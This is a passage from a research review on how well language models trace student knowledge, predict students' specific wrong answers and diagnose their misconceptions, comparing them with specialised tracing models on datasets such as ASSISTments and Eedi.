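Their lead of 0.17 over the best specialised model is as large as the one Piech and colleagues reported for deep knowledge tracing, and most of that earlier lead disappeared when others checked it. Nobody has reported a fault in the data or scoring here, but a second team needs to confirm the AUC of 0.90.

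### A test without question text

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*. They argue that schools shouldn't rely on language models alone for tutoring, because a tutor needs accurate and stable estimates of what each student knows. They compared deep knowledge tracing with Llama 3 8B on about 450,000 answers from the ASSISTments platform, again testing on new students. The Llama prompt gave the number of each past question, the name of the skill it tested and whether the student was right, but not the question itself.

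Deep knowledge tracing predicted whether pupils would answer correctly with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for Llama when prompted and 0.77 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama took 198 hours on two powerful graphics processors, while deep knowledge tracing trained in 51 seconds on a modest one. Deep knowledge tracing also made fewer errors early in a pupil's sequence of answers, when the system has little evidence and a wrong prediction can lead it to assign unsuitable work.

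They then checked whether each model's estimate of a skill moved in the right direction after an answer, up after a right answer and down after a wrong one. The prompted Llama moved it the wrong way 50% of the time, no better than chance. The fine-tuned Llama did so 45% of the time and made bigger jumps. In one case, it cut its estimate for multiplying and dividing integers to 50% just after the pupil had answered correctly. But deep knowledge tracing also moved the wrong way 41% of the time, so it is hard to call its estimates stable.

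Hooshyar and colleagues left out the question text, which removes a language model's main advantage, to test whether the model could follow a pupil's learning from the sequence alone. They note that in *Explainable Few-shot Knowledge Tracing* (2024), GPT-4 matched deep models when the prompt had rich text. But the missing text doesn't fully explain why their result differs from that of Norris and colleagues, whose Llama beat the deep models even with just question numbers and concept names. The evidence suggests that fine-tuned language models are far slower to train and run than specialised models, and that whether they can match them without question text depends on the data.

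### Predicting from a written summary

Even an accurate forecast doesn't tell a teacher what the pupil understands. Berthon and van der Schaar try to get both with a language bottleneck model, which uses two language models in sequence. The first, the encoder, reads the student's history and writes a short summary of what the student knows. The second, the decoder, receives that summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly. The decoder never receives the history, so anything that helps the forecast has to be in the summary:

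summary = encoder(history)

P(right) = decoder(new question, summary)

A teacher can read the summary and change it. In one test, the researchers removed every question on one arithmetic skill from the history, then added a sentence to the summary saying whether the student had mastered that skill. Accuracy rose from 75% to 79%.

Most of their detailed tests use 2,000 artificial students who answer arithmetic questions according to known skills and misconceptions, such as failing whenever a 6 is involved. When GPT-4o was given a perfect description of a student, it predicted 98% of the answers correctly. When it had to write the description itself from the student's history, accuracy fell to 80%. Working out what a student knows from their history is therefore much harder than predicting answers from a description. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' distinction between simulating a student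 and inferring a learner's state.

The researchers also trained an encoder by rewarding summaries that led to correct forecasts on 20 unseen questions. Accuracy improved most for students with two or more misconceptions. In one example, the early summaries missed that a student failed every multiplication by 9, but the final one included it. On average, though, training didn't significantly change how many misconceptions the summaries identified. Forecasts apparently improved because the summaries described students' skills more accurately.

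On the real Eedi data, GPT-5 was 71% accurate when it predicted directly from the student's history and 68% when it predicted from a summary of that history. The best specialised models scored 72%, and always predicting "correct" would score 68%. Berthon and van der Schaar conclude that using a summary usually reduces accuracy only slightly. It lowers ranking performance more, with Gemma 3 27B's AUC falling from 0.76 to 0.67. Training the decoder on 400 students helped, and its AUC reached 0.73 when GPT-5 wrote the summaries.

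The real summaries are also less specific than the artificial examples suggest. One for an Eedi student lists strengths, such as reading timetables, and weaknesses, such as adding algebraic fractions, but no misconceptions. It reads more like a school report than a diagnosis, though a teacher could still use it.

*CIKT* (2025) also has a language model write a profile of the student, but gives the predictor the student's raw history as well. This keeps information that a summary would lose, but the forecast may not depend on the profile. *MERIT* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and gives it stored examples of common error patterns with explanations. All of these systems produce text that a teacher can read, but only the bottleneck guarantees that the forecast came from that text.

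### Knowledge tracing in tutoring conversations

All the studies discussed so far rely on software that marks each answer. In a conversation, a tutor asks small questions along the way, and nobody records whether each reply was right. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (2024) uses GPT-4o to mark each student reply as right or wrong in two existing sets of conversations between mathematics tutors and students. GPT-4o also labels each reply with skills from the Common Core, the American school standards. Tracing models then train on the marks and skill labels and estimate the student's knowledge after every turn.

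Suppose a tutor working on 182 − 125 asks what 12 − 5 is, and the pupil says 7. The system records a success on subtraction facts. If the pupil then leaves the 8 in the tens column unchanged, it records a failure on borrowing. An ordinary tracing model would record only that the final answer was wrong.

The new methods in the paper clearly beat existing tracing models when there was little training data. With enough data, all the methods predicted well. However, GPT-4o labelled the replies as correct or incorrect, so a model can score well by reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes. The data also don't link conversations by the same student, so the method can't yet track a student across sessions.

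In this system, a language model prepares the data and a tracing model can make the forecasts. *Towards LLM-Empowered Knowledge Tracing via LLM-Student Hierarchical Behavior Alignment in Hyperbolic Space* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a language model to invent student answers, which help train a specialised model. Hooshyar and colleagues also favour combining the two kinds of model, with a tracing model estimating what the student knows and a language model writing the explanations.

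### What about stronger models?

There is little evidence on stronger language models. The strongest general model in these tests of right and wrong answers is GPT-5, which Berthon and van der Schaar ran with minimal reasoning. On the Chinese data, it was 81% accurate, below the 85% from always predicting "correct". They could get only yes-or-no answers from OpenAI's models, not probabilities, so they couldn't calculate an AUC. GPT-5 may have ranked students well but misjudged the cut-off, as Gemma did.

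Karbasi let models reason at length and asked them for a probability. OpenAI's o3 reached an AUC of 0.61 on one ASSISTments data set, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.63 and 0.64 on two others. These tests were small, with ten students per data set, and the skill labels in the prompt were poor. For example, a question about how many pages of a book were left was labelled "perimeter". Worden and colleagues gave their models more information, including what students wrote and how many hints they used, but the best AUC on *FoundationalASSIST* was 0.559.

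*StudentSim*, the most recent relevant test, measures how well models predict which option a student picks, not just whether it is right. GPT-4o matched the choices of 15 mathematics students 51% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 61% of the time, so newer models may be getting better at this without special training. A small model trained on each student's own records did slightly better, at 64%, a difference of only about 26 out of 990 answers. No published study appears to test a general model newer than these on predicting right and wrong answers.

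### A comparison that would settle it

To settle this, researchers would need to run all the methods on the same students and questions, using several data sets that include the question text. The specialised methods should include well-tuned deep models, with and without the question text, and the logistic regression that did well in Gervet and colleagues' tests. The language-model methods should include Norris and colleagues' method, run by a different team, and a current frontier model that is allowed to reason before it answers.

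The prompted model should also receive the share of earlier students who got each question right, which any real platform would have. Otherwise, the test mixes up judging how hard a question is with judging what a student knows. Comparing the model with a program that uses only each question's success rate and the student's average would show how much of the model's score comes from modelling the student beyond those two numbers.

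Researchers should report AUC, accuracy against the majority baseline, and whether the predicted probabilities match how often students succeed. They should test on new students and, separately, on a few hundred new questions, and vary the amount of training data, because the specialised models may do better than language models when trained on a million answers but worse when trained on ten thousand.

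If the fine-tuned language model still had a large lead on old questions over specialised models that were also given the question text, it would be using patterns in students' histories that existing methods miss. If it led only on new questions, a platform could use it to predict answers to each new question, then switch to a specialised model that is far cheaper to run once enough students had answered.

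## Can they predict which mistake a student will make?

A model can predict that a pupil will get 182 − 125 wrong without predicting what the pupil will write. Suppose 100 pupils miss this question. Sixty subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and write 63, 25 borrow without reducing the tens column and write 67, and the remaining 15 write other numbers.

If researchers ask a program for mistakes that some pupil might make, 63 and 67 are both good answers. If they ask for the most common mistake, only 63 is a good answer. If they ask what one particular pupil will write, the program needs some way to tell the 60 pupils from the 25. Studies of language models have set all three tasks, and much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from comparing scores on different tasks.

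### Inventing plausible mistakes

Zengaffinen and colleagues took 429 school mathematics questions from Eedi, each with three distractors (wrong answer options) written by experts. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write three distractors for each question, then measured the share of the experts' distractors that each model reproduced. When the models answered without reasoning first, DeepSeek reproduced 34% and GLM 42%. When they reasoned first, both reproduced 52%. Reasoning also reduced the average number of DeepSeek's three distractors that were actually correct answers from 0.39 to 0.02.

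The researchers sorted the steps in the models' written reasoning into eight strategies, which they drew partly from research on test writing and partly from the reasoning itself. GPT-4.1 then labelled 240 pieces of reasoning, and its labels agreed closely with the researchers' own on a sample of 32. The examples in this table apply the strategies to 182 − 125. The last column shows how many times, on average, DeepSeek used each strategy per question when it reasoned at length.

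| Strategy | Example | Times per question |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the task | "I need three wrong answers" | 11.4 |
| Referring to the correct answer | "182 − 125 is 57" | 10.3 |
| Describing an error | "A student might not borrow" | 21.6 |
| Simulating the error | "So they take 2 from 5 in the ones column" | 6.1 |
| Stating a wrong answer | "63" | 37.4 |
| Checking plausibility | "Many students would do this" | 8.6 |
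| Choosing the final set | "Keep 63, 67 and 307" | 3.4 |
| Reconsidering | "Actually, is 307 too far off?" | 7.4 |

The models usually solved the problem first. In about three-quarters of those cases, they then departed from the correct solution at a particular step, much as a pupil with a bug does. Only about 3% of the reasoning relied on a superficial change to the right answer, such as flipping its sign. Yuan and colleagues worried that capable models would disguise an expert's solution this way, but they rarely did so here, at least when inventing distractors.

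The researchers then looked for the stage where the process fails. They gave DeepSeek a question with an expert's description of one error, and asked what a student who made that error would answer. By their own check, 92% of its answers fitted the description, but only 62% matched a distractor that the expert had written for that error. For (6 + 9m)/3, a student who divides only one of the terms by 3 could write 2 + 9m or 6 + 3m, so the description alone doesn't determine the answer. This limits any test that looks for one exact answer to a stated misconception, such as Ross and Andreas's evaluation of MISTAKE.

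Most failures happened because the model didn't find the correct solution or chose badly among the wrong answers it had thought of. In 30 low-scoring questions, DeepSeek discarded about one reasonable wrong answer per question. Giving it the correct answer in the prompt raised its score from 0.52 to 0.56. The paper reports this as a statistically significant 8% improvement, where the 8% is relative to the original score. A prompt that made DeepSeek follow the recommended steps in order scored 0.55, which the paper does not count as a significant gain, so the evidence for supplying the answer is a small difference in scores.

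The scores also depend on which distractors the experts wrote. A model gets no credit for predicting a mistake that thousands of pupils make if the expert left it out, but it gets full credit for matching an expert's distractor that nobody picks.

### Wrong programs that look like students' work

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared mistakes invented by language models with mistakes made by students in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*. The student programs came from 410 students in an introductory Java course at Virginia Tech. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave wrong results, which left 74,080 different programs for 37 problems. Five language models wrote incorrect programs for the same problems, each with exactly one logical error.

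The researchers represented each program as a tree of its parts, such as loops and conditions, and measured the distance between two programs by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Diversity is the average distance between the wrong programs a model wrote for the same problem. Alignment is the average distance from each of those programs to the closest wrong program by a real student, so lower is better. The ranges in this table cover three ways of prompting: a plain request, a request to describe the slip before writing the code, and a loop in which the model criticises and revises its own work.

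| Model | Distance between its own programs | Distance to the closest student program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47–63 | 16–25 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43–55 | 16–40 |
| GPT-4o | 25–40 | 20–50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59–73 | 57–87 |
| GPT-5 | 53–60 | 81–101 |

Gemini's errors were the most varied but far from anything students wrote, while GPT-4o's were closer to students' work but more alike. Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both variety and closeness to students' work. GPT-5's programs were closer to one another than to any student's, which may reflect its style of writing Java as much as its choice of errors. The distance measure can't separate style from errors, and like CodeBLEU it barely changes when an error is in a single symbol.

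Scoring by the closest match is also lenient. There were about 2,000 different student programs per problem, and a model scores well if its program resembles just one of them. It gets the same credit for matching a mistake that one student made as for matching one that half the class made.

The researchers then mixed students' incorrect programs with incorrect programs written by Claude Sonnet 4, and two raters judged 401 of them without knowing the source. The raters judged 164 of the 196 model-written programs (83.7%) to be a student's work. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the generated errors are "functionally indistinguishable" from real ones, but they don't report how often the raters judged the real programs to be a student's work. If that figure was also about 84%, the raters couldn't tell the two apart, but if it was 99%, they often could. Only one rater judged each program,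 so the study can't measure how often the raters agreed.

The raters also scored each error from 1 to 5 for how authentic it seemed. The model's errors averaged 4.27 and the real students' errors averaged 3.78, so the imitations seemed more real than the originals. The types of error suggest why:

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as stopping a loop one step early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
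| Doesn't fit a single named type | 28.3% | 7.1% |

More than a quarter of the students' programs had several faults or a wrong overall approach, or were otherwise hard to classify. The model wrote textbook errors, as instructed, and the rating scale favoured errors that showed one clear misconception. Keramati and colleagues describe the model as an "idealized novice". Its errors are useful for teaching one misconception at a time, but the mix is very different from the mix of errors the class made.

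The models' programs also became less like the students', and generally more varied, as students struggled more with a problem. The researchers measured struggle by the number of submissions, which averaged 1,187 per problem in the easiest third and 4,125 in the hardest. The trend may be partly an effect of length, because longer programs leave more room for differences. But the harder problems also had more student programs to match, which should have made a close match easier to find. If the trend is real, the models imitate students least well on the problems where a teacher would most want to know what students will do.

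### Picking the most common mistake

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with whole groups of students. They collected 3,202 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science, reading and other subjects, along with the share of students who chose each option. Every question had three wrong options. They gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, without asking them to imitate students, and measured how likely each model was to give each answer.

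The researchers measured this in two ways. In one, they gave the model all four options, labelled A to D, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. In the other, they gave it only the question and recorded the probability it assigned to the text of each option. With letters, the probabilities that the larger models assigned to the wrong options correlated with students' choices at 0.28 to 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With text, the correlation was only 0.13 to 0.18. Liu and colleagues suggest that letters worked better because students also compare the options side by side.

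They then looked only at the questions each model got wrong. With letters, the model picked the distractor students chose most often 49% to 59% of the time, and with text, 39% to 44%. Picking one of the three distractors at random would give 33%. So the models' mistakes resemble students' mistakes more than chance explains, even though nobody trained them for this.

The paper also reports an alignment score, which is easier to misread because random picks can score high. The score is the share of students who chose the model's distractor divided by the share who chose the most popular one. In the paper's example, 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three distractors, so a model that picks the second one scores 20/30, or 0.67. Picking distractors at random would average 0.72 in that example, while the models averaged 0.73 to 0.80 with letters.

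When the largest Qwen model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 59% of the time, but it got only 435 of the 3,202 questions wrong, and these may have had unusually tempting distractors. The smallest Qwen got 1,781 wrong and picked the students' favourite in 52% of them. Because small models make many mistakes that are about as student-like, Liu and colleagues propose them as a cheap source of distractors. However, the models in this study only chose among distractors that test writers had already written, which is much easier than thinking of them.

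Worden and colleagues gave four models 236 multiple-choice mathematics questions, with the right answers marked, and asked which wrong answer students choose most often. In a separate test, they asked which wrong answer students choose least often.

| Model | Most common distractor | Least common distractor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 35.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 47.9% | 39.7% |
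| Qwen3-Next 80B, with reasoning | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Random guessing | 35.8% | 35.8% |

Three of the four models beat guessing on the most common distractor, by 4 to 12 percentage points, but three did worse than guessing on the least common. Worden and colleagues suggest that the models recognise well-known misconceptions from teaching materials but can't tell why other errors are rare. Reasoning made Qwen worse on both tests. The sample is small, especially for questions with four distractors, where the reported percentages are consistent with only 13 questions.

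The models also had trouble judging which questions separate strong students from weak ones. Given two questions, they picked the harder one 64% to 69% of the time, but the one that separated students better only 31% to 47% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, which suggests the models were consistently wrong about what makes a question informative. The researchers think the models assumed that harder questions were more informative, although a question that almost everyone fails does little to separate students.

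The scores for predicting the most common distractor look less poor next to those of teachers. The science teachers in Sadler's study scored only 42.7%, though they were given different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Training may help. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, trained a model to judge which of two distractors students would find more tempting in computer science questions, and it was about as accurate as human experts. Simulating a whole class doesn't seem to be an easy alternative. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated classes had the same most popular wrong answer as real students on only about 31% to 47% of questions.

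### Predicting one student's answer

The main evidence on individual students comes from Worden and colleagues, whose data set, FoundationalASSIST, records 1.7 million answers by 5,000 students to 3,395 mathematics problems, mostly from grades 6 to 8. Students filled in a blank for 1.2 million of these answers. Each student answered 344 problems on average, so a program has plenty of history to work from.

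The researchers tested the models on 500 students. Starting with each student's 50th problem, they split the problems into groups of ten and selected the first one the student got right and the first one the student got wrong in each group. The prompt contained the student's history up to that point, including what the student wrote. The model had to predict whether the next answer would be right and exactly what it would be. This produced about 27,700 predictions per model.

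| Model | Exact answer, all cases | When the platform marked it right | When the student's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.2% | 62.9% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.3% | 72.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 35.5% | 50.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, with reasoning | 38.5% | 57.6% | 12.9% |

The models correctly predicted about four in ten student answers (first column), but most of these were right answers, which a model can find by solving the problem. Out of 1,000 of Llama's predictions, the platform marked the student right in about 513 cases, and Llama matched 372 of those answers. It also matched 71 of the other 487, but most of these were right answers too. The platform gives no credit to a student who asks for a hint or looks at the solution, even if the student then enters the right answer. At most 18 of Llama's 443 total matches were mistakes.

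A program that always predicted the right answer would match at least 513 out of 1,000, more than any of the four models, without using any information about the student. In the mathematics test in *StudentSim*, 70.6% of the students' answers were right, so the same strategy would have scored higher than even the simulators trained on each student, which matched 64%.

The format of the question also matters. On problems with one correct option, the models matched 38% to 47% of answers, while guessing would match about 41%, because many of the problems have only two options. With two options, predicting that a student will fail also predicts the exact mistake, which helps a model that often predicts failure. Qwen without reasoning matched 47% of the options chosen by students who were marked wrong on these problems, but only 32% of those chosen by students who were marked right. Llama, which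 nearly always predicted success, matched 13% for students marked wrong and 66% for students marked right.

### Why models miss the wrong answers

Llama predicted success about equally often for students who went on to succeed and those who went on to fail. It correctly predicted 85.4% of the successes but only 12.6% of the failures, so a tutor using its forecasts would rarely offer help before a mistake. GPT-OSS correctly predicted 43% of the failures and Qwen 51%, but Qwen correctly predicted only 57% of the successes. Worden and colleagues attribute this bias toward predicting success to training text, which contains far more correct solutions than student errors.

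Telling a model to answer as a weak student doesn't necessarily remove its bias toward correct answers. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and told them to answer as students at five levels of mastery. The models answered 96.8% to 100% of the questions correctly at every level, including that of a struggling student who had mastered little algebra, so they could rarely reproduce a student's mistake.

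Their remedy is to have a separate program, not the language model, decide which mistake a simulated student makes. The program assigns the student a probability of knowing each step in the solution, draws at random to see which steps fail, and uses the failed step to choose the wrong option. In one question, a driver wants to spend $5 less a week on petrol that costs $4 a gallon, in a car that travels 25 miles per gallon. The right equation for the number of miles to cut is (4/25)m = 5. A student who turns the rate upside down chooses (25/4)m = 5, and one who misreads the saving chooses (4/25)m = 95. With this method, accuracy ranged from 44% for the weakest simulated students to 85% for the strongest. Because these students were invented, the result shows that the method can produce specific mistakes at a chosen rate, not that it can predict a real student's mistakes.

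In Worden and colleagues' tests, giving a model a longer record of a student's answers made almost no difference to its predictions, though a longer record should help it tell which mistakes that student tends to make. With 50 to 400 earlier answers in the prompt, every model's AUC for predicting whether the student would answer correctly stayed between about 0.5 and 0.6. The share of predictions that matched the student's exact answer was also flat, except for Llama's, which rose from 37% to 48%. The researchers discount this rise because Llama mostly gave the correct answer whatever the student's history.

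The researchers suggest that language models have no built-in way to keep a running estimate of what a student knows. They also note that the prompted models had only one student's record, the same limitation they had when predicting whether answers would be right or wrong. The models had no data showing, for example, that most students who miss a certain problem write 27. All four were general-purpose, open-weight models that the researchers didn't fine-tune, so fine-tuned or newer models may do better.

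### How much of a mistake is predictable?

A match of 4% to 14% on wrong answers is hard to judge because nobody knows how high the score could go. Some wrong answers are slips, which no student model could predict, and students don't apply even real misconceptions consistently. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, about half the students who made the error of working from left to right on one question didn't repeat it on a second, so a program that had correctly identified the error and expected it again would have mispredicted those students' second answers.

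A language model shows knowledge of the pupil only if it predicts wrong answers better than a table of common ones. For 182 − 125, always predicting 63 would be right for 60 of the 100 pupils who miss the problem, so a model would have to beat that figure. Worden and colleagues don't report this baseline for exact answers, although their data would allow it. They have about 500 answers per problem on average, more than a third of them wrong, which is enough to list the common mistakes for most problems.

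A fair test would put that list in the prompt and ask the model to choose the mistake that fits the student's record. It would count only wrong answers and report separately on students who had already made the same error several times. If the model did no better than the list even for those students, it wasn't using the evidence of their misconception. If it did better only for them, a tutor could rely on its predictions for students with a stable error and use the list for everyone else.

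## Can they work out why a student made a mistake?

A tutor who sees a pupil's wrong answer, such as 63 for 182 − 125, has to work backwards to the rule that produced it. Zengaffinen and colleagues found that language models can usually apply a faulty rule that someone has described to them. Finding the rule from an answer is harder, because several rules can give the same answer.

### Choosing among four explanations

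*MalAlgoQA* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2024) treats diagnosing a student's mistake as a matching task. It contains 807 mathematics and 290 reading questions for grades 3 to 11, each with four options and a written reason for every option. The model was given a question, one option and all four reasons, and had to pick the reason that led to that option.

In one question, a student makes each side of a 3-inch square 3 inches longer, and the model has to say how many times larger the area becomes. The right answer is 4, because the area goes from 9 to 36. A student who answers 9 has squared the change in length, and one who answers 2 has compared the sides instead of the areas. These are the scores in mathematics when the models reasoned step by step:

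| Model | Reason behind the right answer | Reason behind a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.3% | 14.7% |

On wrong answers, GPT-3.5 scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It may have solved the problem and then picked the reason that matched its own solution. When it answered without reasoning first, it scored 35.8%.

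These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o suggests current ones would do better. But a high score would still be weak evidence that a model can diagnose mistakes. Many of the reasons describe a calculation, so a model can carry out all four and see which one gives the option. A tutor doesn't have a list of four that is sure to contain the right reason.

### The 2024 Eedi competition

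Eedi writes the wrong options in its questions to reveal particular misconceptions, but it had no labels linking each option to a misconception. In 2024 it ran a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle, described in its paper *From Wrong Answers to Real Insights*, to find programs that could supply these labels. A program received a question and one wrong option, and had to find the matching description in a list of 2,587 misconceptions. For example, the right answer to 5 × 4 + 6 ÷ 2 is 23. A student who works from left to right gets 20, then 26, then 13, so the program should match 13 to the description of that error.

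Each program could submit 25 guesses in order. It earned 1 point if the right description came first, 1/2 if it came second, 1/25 if it came last, and nothing if it was missing. The final score, mean average precision at 25 (MAP@25), is the average over all the wrong options:

MAP@k = (1/N) × the sum of 1/r for every case where r ≤ k

Here N is the number of wrong options and r is the position of the right description.

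The top three teams first used a language model to convert each wrong option and each description into a list of numbers, then retrieved the descriptions closest to the option. Another model read and ranked this shortlist. The winning team fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen model on about 1,800 real examples and 10,000 synthetic ones. It also had Claude write a short explanation of how a student might reach each wrong answer, which helped with the ranking. Synthetic examples were useful because many misconceptions in the test never appeared in the training data.

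CLIST's *Eedi* (2024), a page of standings, lists scores of 0.56 for the team in 13th place and 0.45 for the team in 225th. A score of 0.56 could mean that the right description came first 56% of the time and was missing otherwise, or that it came first only 12% of the time and second in every other case. Either way, a shortlist of this quality could save time for a teacher who checks the labels, which is what Eedi wanted.

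However, the competition data contained no information about individual students. The labels record which misconception an expert linked to each option, but a student may have chosen that option by guessing or misreading the question. A program could therefore get a perfect score without any evidence about why a student went wrong.

*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) came closer to diagnosing real pupils. It used 922 conversations from an online platform in which a tutor discussed a pupil's wrong answer and then named the misconception. The data had 546 different misconception labels, most of which occurred only once, and the researchers tested on labels absent from training. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the whole list and asked to rank the ten most likely labels, it put the right one first less often than a keyword-matching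 program did.

Claude did better when it wrote its own description of the misconception, retrieved similar labels and then ranked them. A fine-tuned Qwen model with only seven billion parameters did about as well using the same three steps. Fine-tuning taught the small models to write short descriptions in the tutors' style, so part of their improvement came from matching the wording of the labels.

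### The 2025 competition

The next competition included students' own words. *Detecting Math Misconceptions* (Rittle-Johnson, Adler and colleagues, 2025) describes its 52,463 explanations of answers to 15 Eedi questions. Students wrote 38,095 of these, and a program paraphrased some of them to produce the rest. Trained raters decided whether each explanation was correct, showed one of two to four known errors for that question, or was wrong in some other way. For 2/3 × 5, for example, 23% of the explanations showed that the student had turned 5 into 5/5, which gives 10/15 instead of 10/3.

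The programs received the question, the option the student chose and the student's explanation. They had to predict a label that combined whether the option was right, what kind of explanation it was and which error it contained. There were 65 labels, according to superyin37, a competitor who won a silver medal. Each program had three guesses, and the correct label scored 1 point as the first guess, 1/2 as the second and 1/3 as the third.

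More than 1,850 teams entered. The best scored above 0.948 and the top thousand all scored above 0.941, according to The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025), which the organisers wrote. With three guesses allowed, a score of 0.948 means the first guess was right at least 89.6% of the time.

The top teams combined several language models with 32 to 72 billion parameters:

- The winners listed all the possible labels after the student's explanation and had the model score each one separately in a single pass.
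- The second-placed team generated 80,000 synthetic examples. It also trained on the averaged predictions of earlier models, partly to allow for ambiguous human labels.
- The third-placed team trained its models on related questions as well, such as whether the answer was right, and ran its largest models only on the explanations that the others were unsure about.

*MiRAGE* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model receives a student's explanation with one proposed label and may reply only "Yes" or "No". The system ranks the labels by how strongly the model favours "Yes" for each one.

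The jump from about 0.56 to 0.95 mostly reflects an easier task. The training and test data shared the same 15 questions, and teams could rule out any label that had never occurred with a question. Since the answer key shows whether the chosen option was right, a program usually had to choose among four to six kinds of explanation. It could also read what the student wrote. The Learning Agency acknowledges that the methods may not transfer to new questions and suggests testing this. Still, the score shows that a fine-tuned model with thousands of examples from the same question can sort explanations much as trained raters do.

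### Right answers with wrong reasoning

A high average can also hide failures on rare cases. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) examined 20,964 of the real responses. In 343 of them (1.6%), the student had the right answer but flawed reasoning. A program could mislabel all 343 and still score above 0.98.

One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 to get 3, then putting a minus sign in front because the numbers were negative. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. The (−8) − (−5) question and one about equivalent fractions produced 71% of the cases, because in both a common faulty method gives the right answer. Question writers could avoid this by checking that known faulty methods give wrong answers with the numbers they choose.

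Two small fine-tuned models, T5 and BERT, were nearly perfect at recognising wrong answers but caught fewer than 58% of the 61 test cases in which a right answer hid a misconception. When BERT missed one, the student's answer had influenced its decision more than the explanation had, which suggests that it treated a right answer as proof of sound reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers prompted but didn't fine-tune, caught 84% and correctly passed 94% of the students whose reasoning was sound. The tasks differ too much to compare these results directly with GPT-4o's much lower scores on MalAlgoQA. The researchers didn't test the far larger models that won the competition.

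Even so, false alarms outnumber real detections because these cases are so rare. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026), a follow-up, tested Google's Gemma 4 26B, which also caught 84% but wrongly flagged 18% of the students with sound reasoning. In 1,000 responses, Gemma would find about 13 of the roughly 16 hidden misconceptions, but it would also flag about 108 students who had understood the question. A teacher who received every flag would probably soon ignore them. If each flag led only to another question from the tutoring software, false alarms would do little harm.

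### Judging steps in a proof

Software that diagnoses reasoning can also make the opposite mistake and reject a valid but unexpected method. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models for both mistakes in propositional logic, where students use fixed rules to derive a conclusion from given statements.

The researchers took 516 partly finished proofs from a tutoring system used in an American university course. For each of the 32 problems, they built a graph of every statement that the system's 15 rules allow. A step is optimal if it brings the proof closer to the conclusion, and valid but suboptimal if the rules allow it but it doesn't. It is incorrect if no rule allows it, or if the student justifies it with the wrong rule. In the role of tutor, each model saw the next step in the expert's solution and had to classify the student's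 step as optimal, suboptimal or incorrect.

The models almost always recognised optimal steps, which they could compare with the expert's. They had much more trouble with the rest:

| Model | Rejected valid but suboptimal steps | Accepted incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 54.7% | 28.3% |
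| Mistral Large | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.1% | 6.5% |

If a model accepted or rejected steps without regard to their content, its two error rates would add up to 100%. They add up to about 67% for GPT-4.1, the best of the seven, and 98% for Llama, which rejected nearly everything that differed from the expert's step. Gemini and DeepSeek made the opposite mistake and accepted most steps.

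Giving the models the rule and statements behind the expert's step made almost no difference. Having a model review another tutor's feedback made almost no difference either, because the reviewer often repeated the first tutor's mistake. For example, one proof contained the statement "it is not the case that G is false and B is true". The student concluded that G and B were both true, although it follows only that G is true or B is false. The first tutor congratulated the student on the step. The reviewer called it a good attempt and suggested trying the expert's rule first, without saying that the step was wrong.

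These rates may not apply to real students, because the tutoring system's records didn't include students' reasoning and the models wrote the steps themselves. Each model tried to find the best next step, then judged its own work as a tutor. A model that has misapplied a rule is likely to misjudge the same rule again, so the test partly measures whether a model can detect its own mistakes. Comparisons between the models are also rough because they judged different sets of steps. The newest model came out in 2025.

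Yasir and colleagues recommend using the graph to diagnose steps and a language model to discuss them with the student. That works in propositional logic because a program can list every valid step, but nobody can list every way a student might misread a word problem.

### Many routes to the same wrong answer

Even a perfect model would sometimes be unable to identify the cause of a single answer. In one of Mitton and colleagues' conversations, a pupil had answered 14 to 7². The tutor labelled the mistake as confusing squaring with doubling, while their system diagnosed it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both rules give 14, and the conversation doesn't show which one the pupil used, because the tutor explained that 7² means 7 × 7 without asking where the 14 came from. The system's diagnosis may therefore be right even though it doesn't match the label. Asking the pupil for 7³ would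 have distinguished the two, because doubling gives 14 and multiplying by the exponent gives 21.

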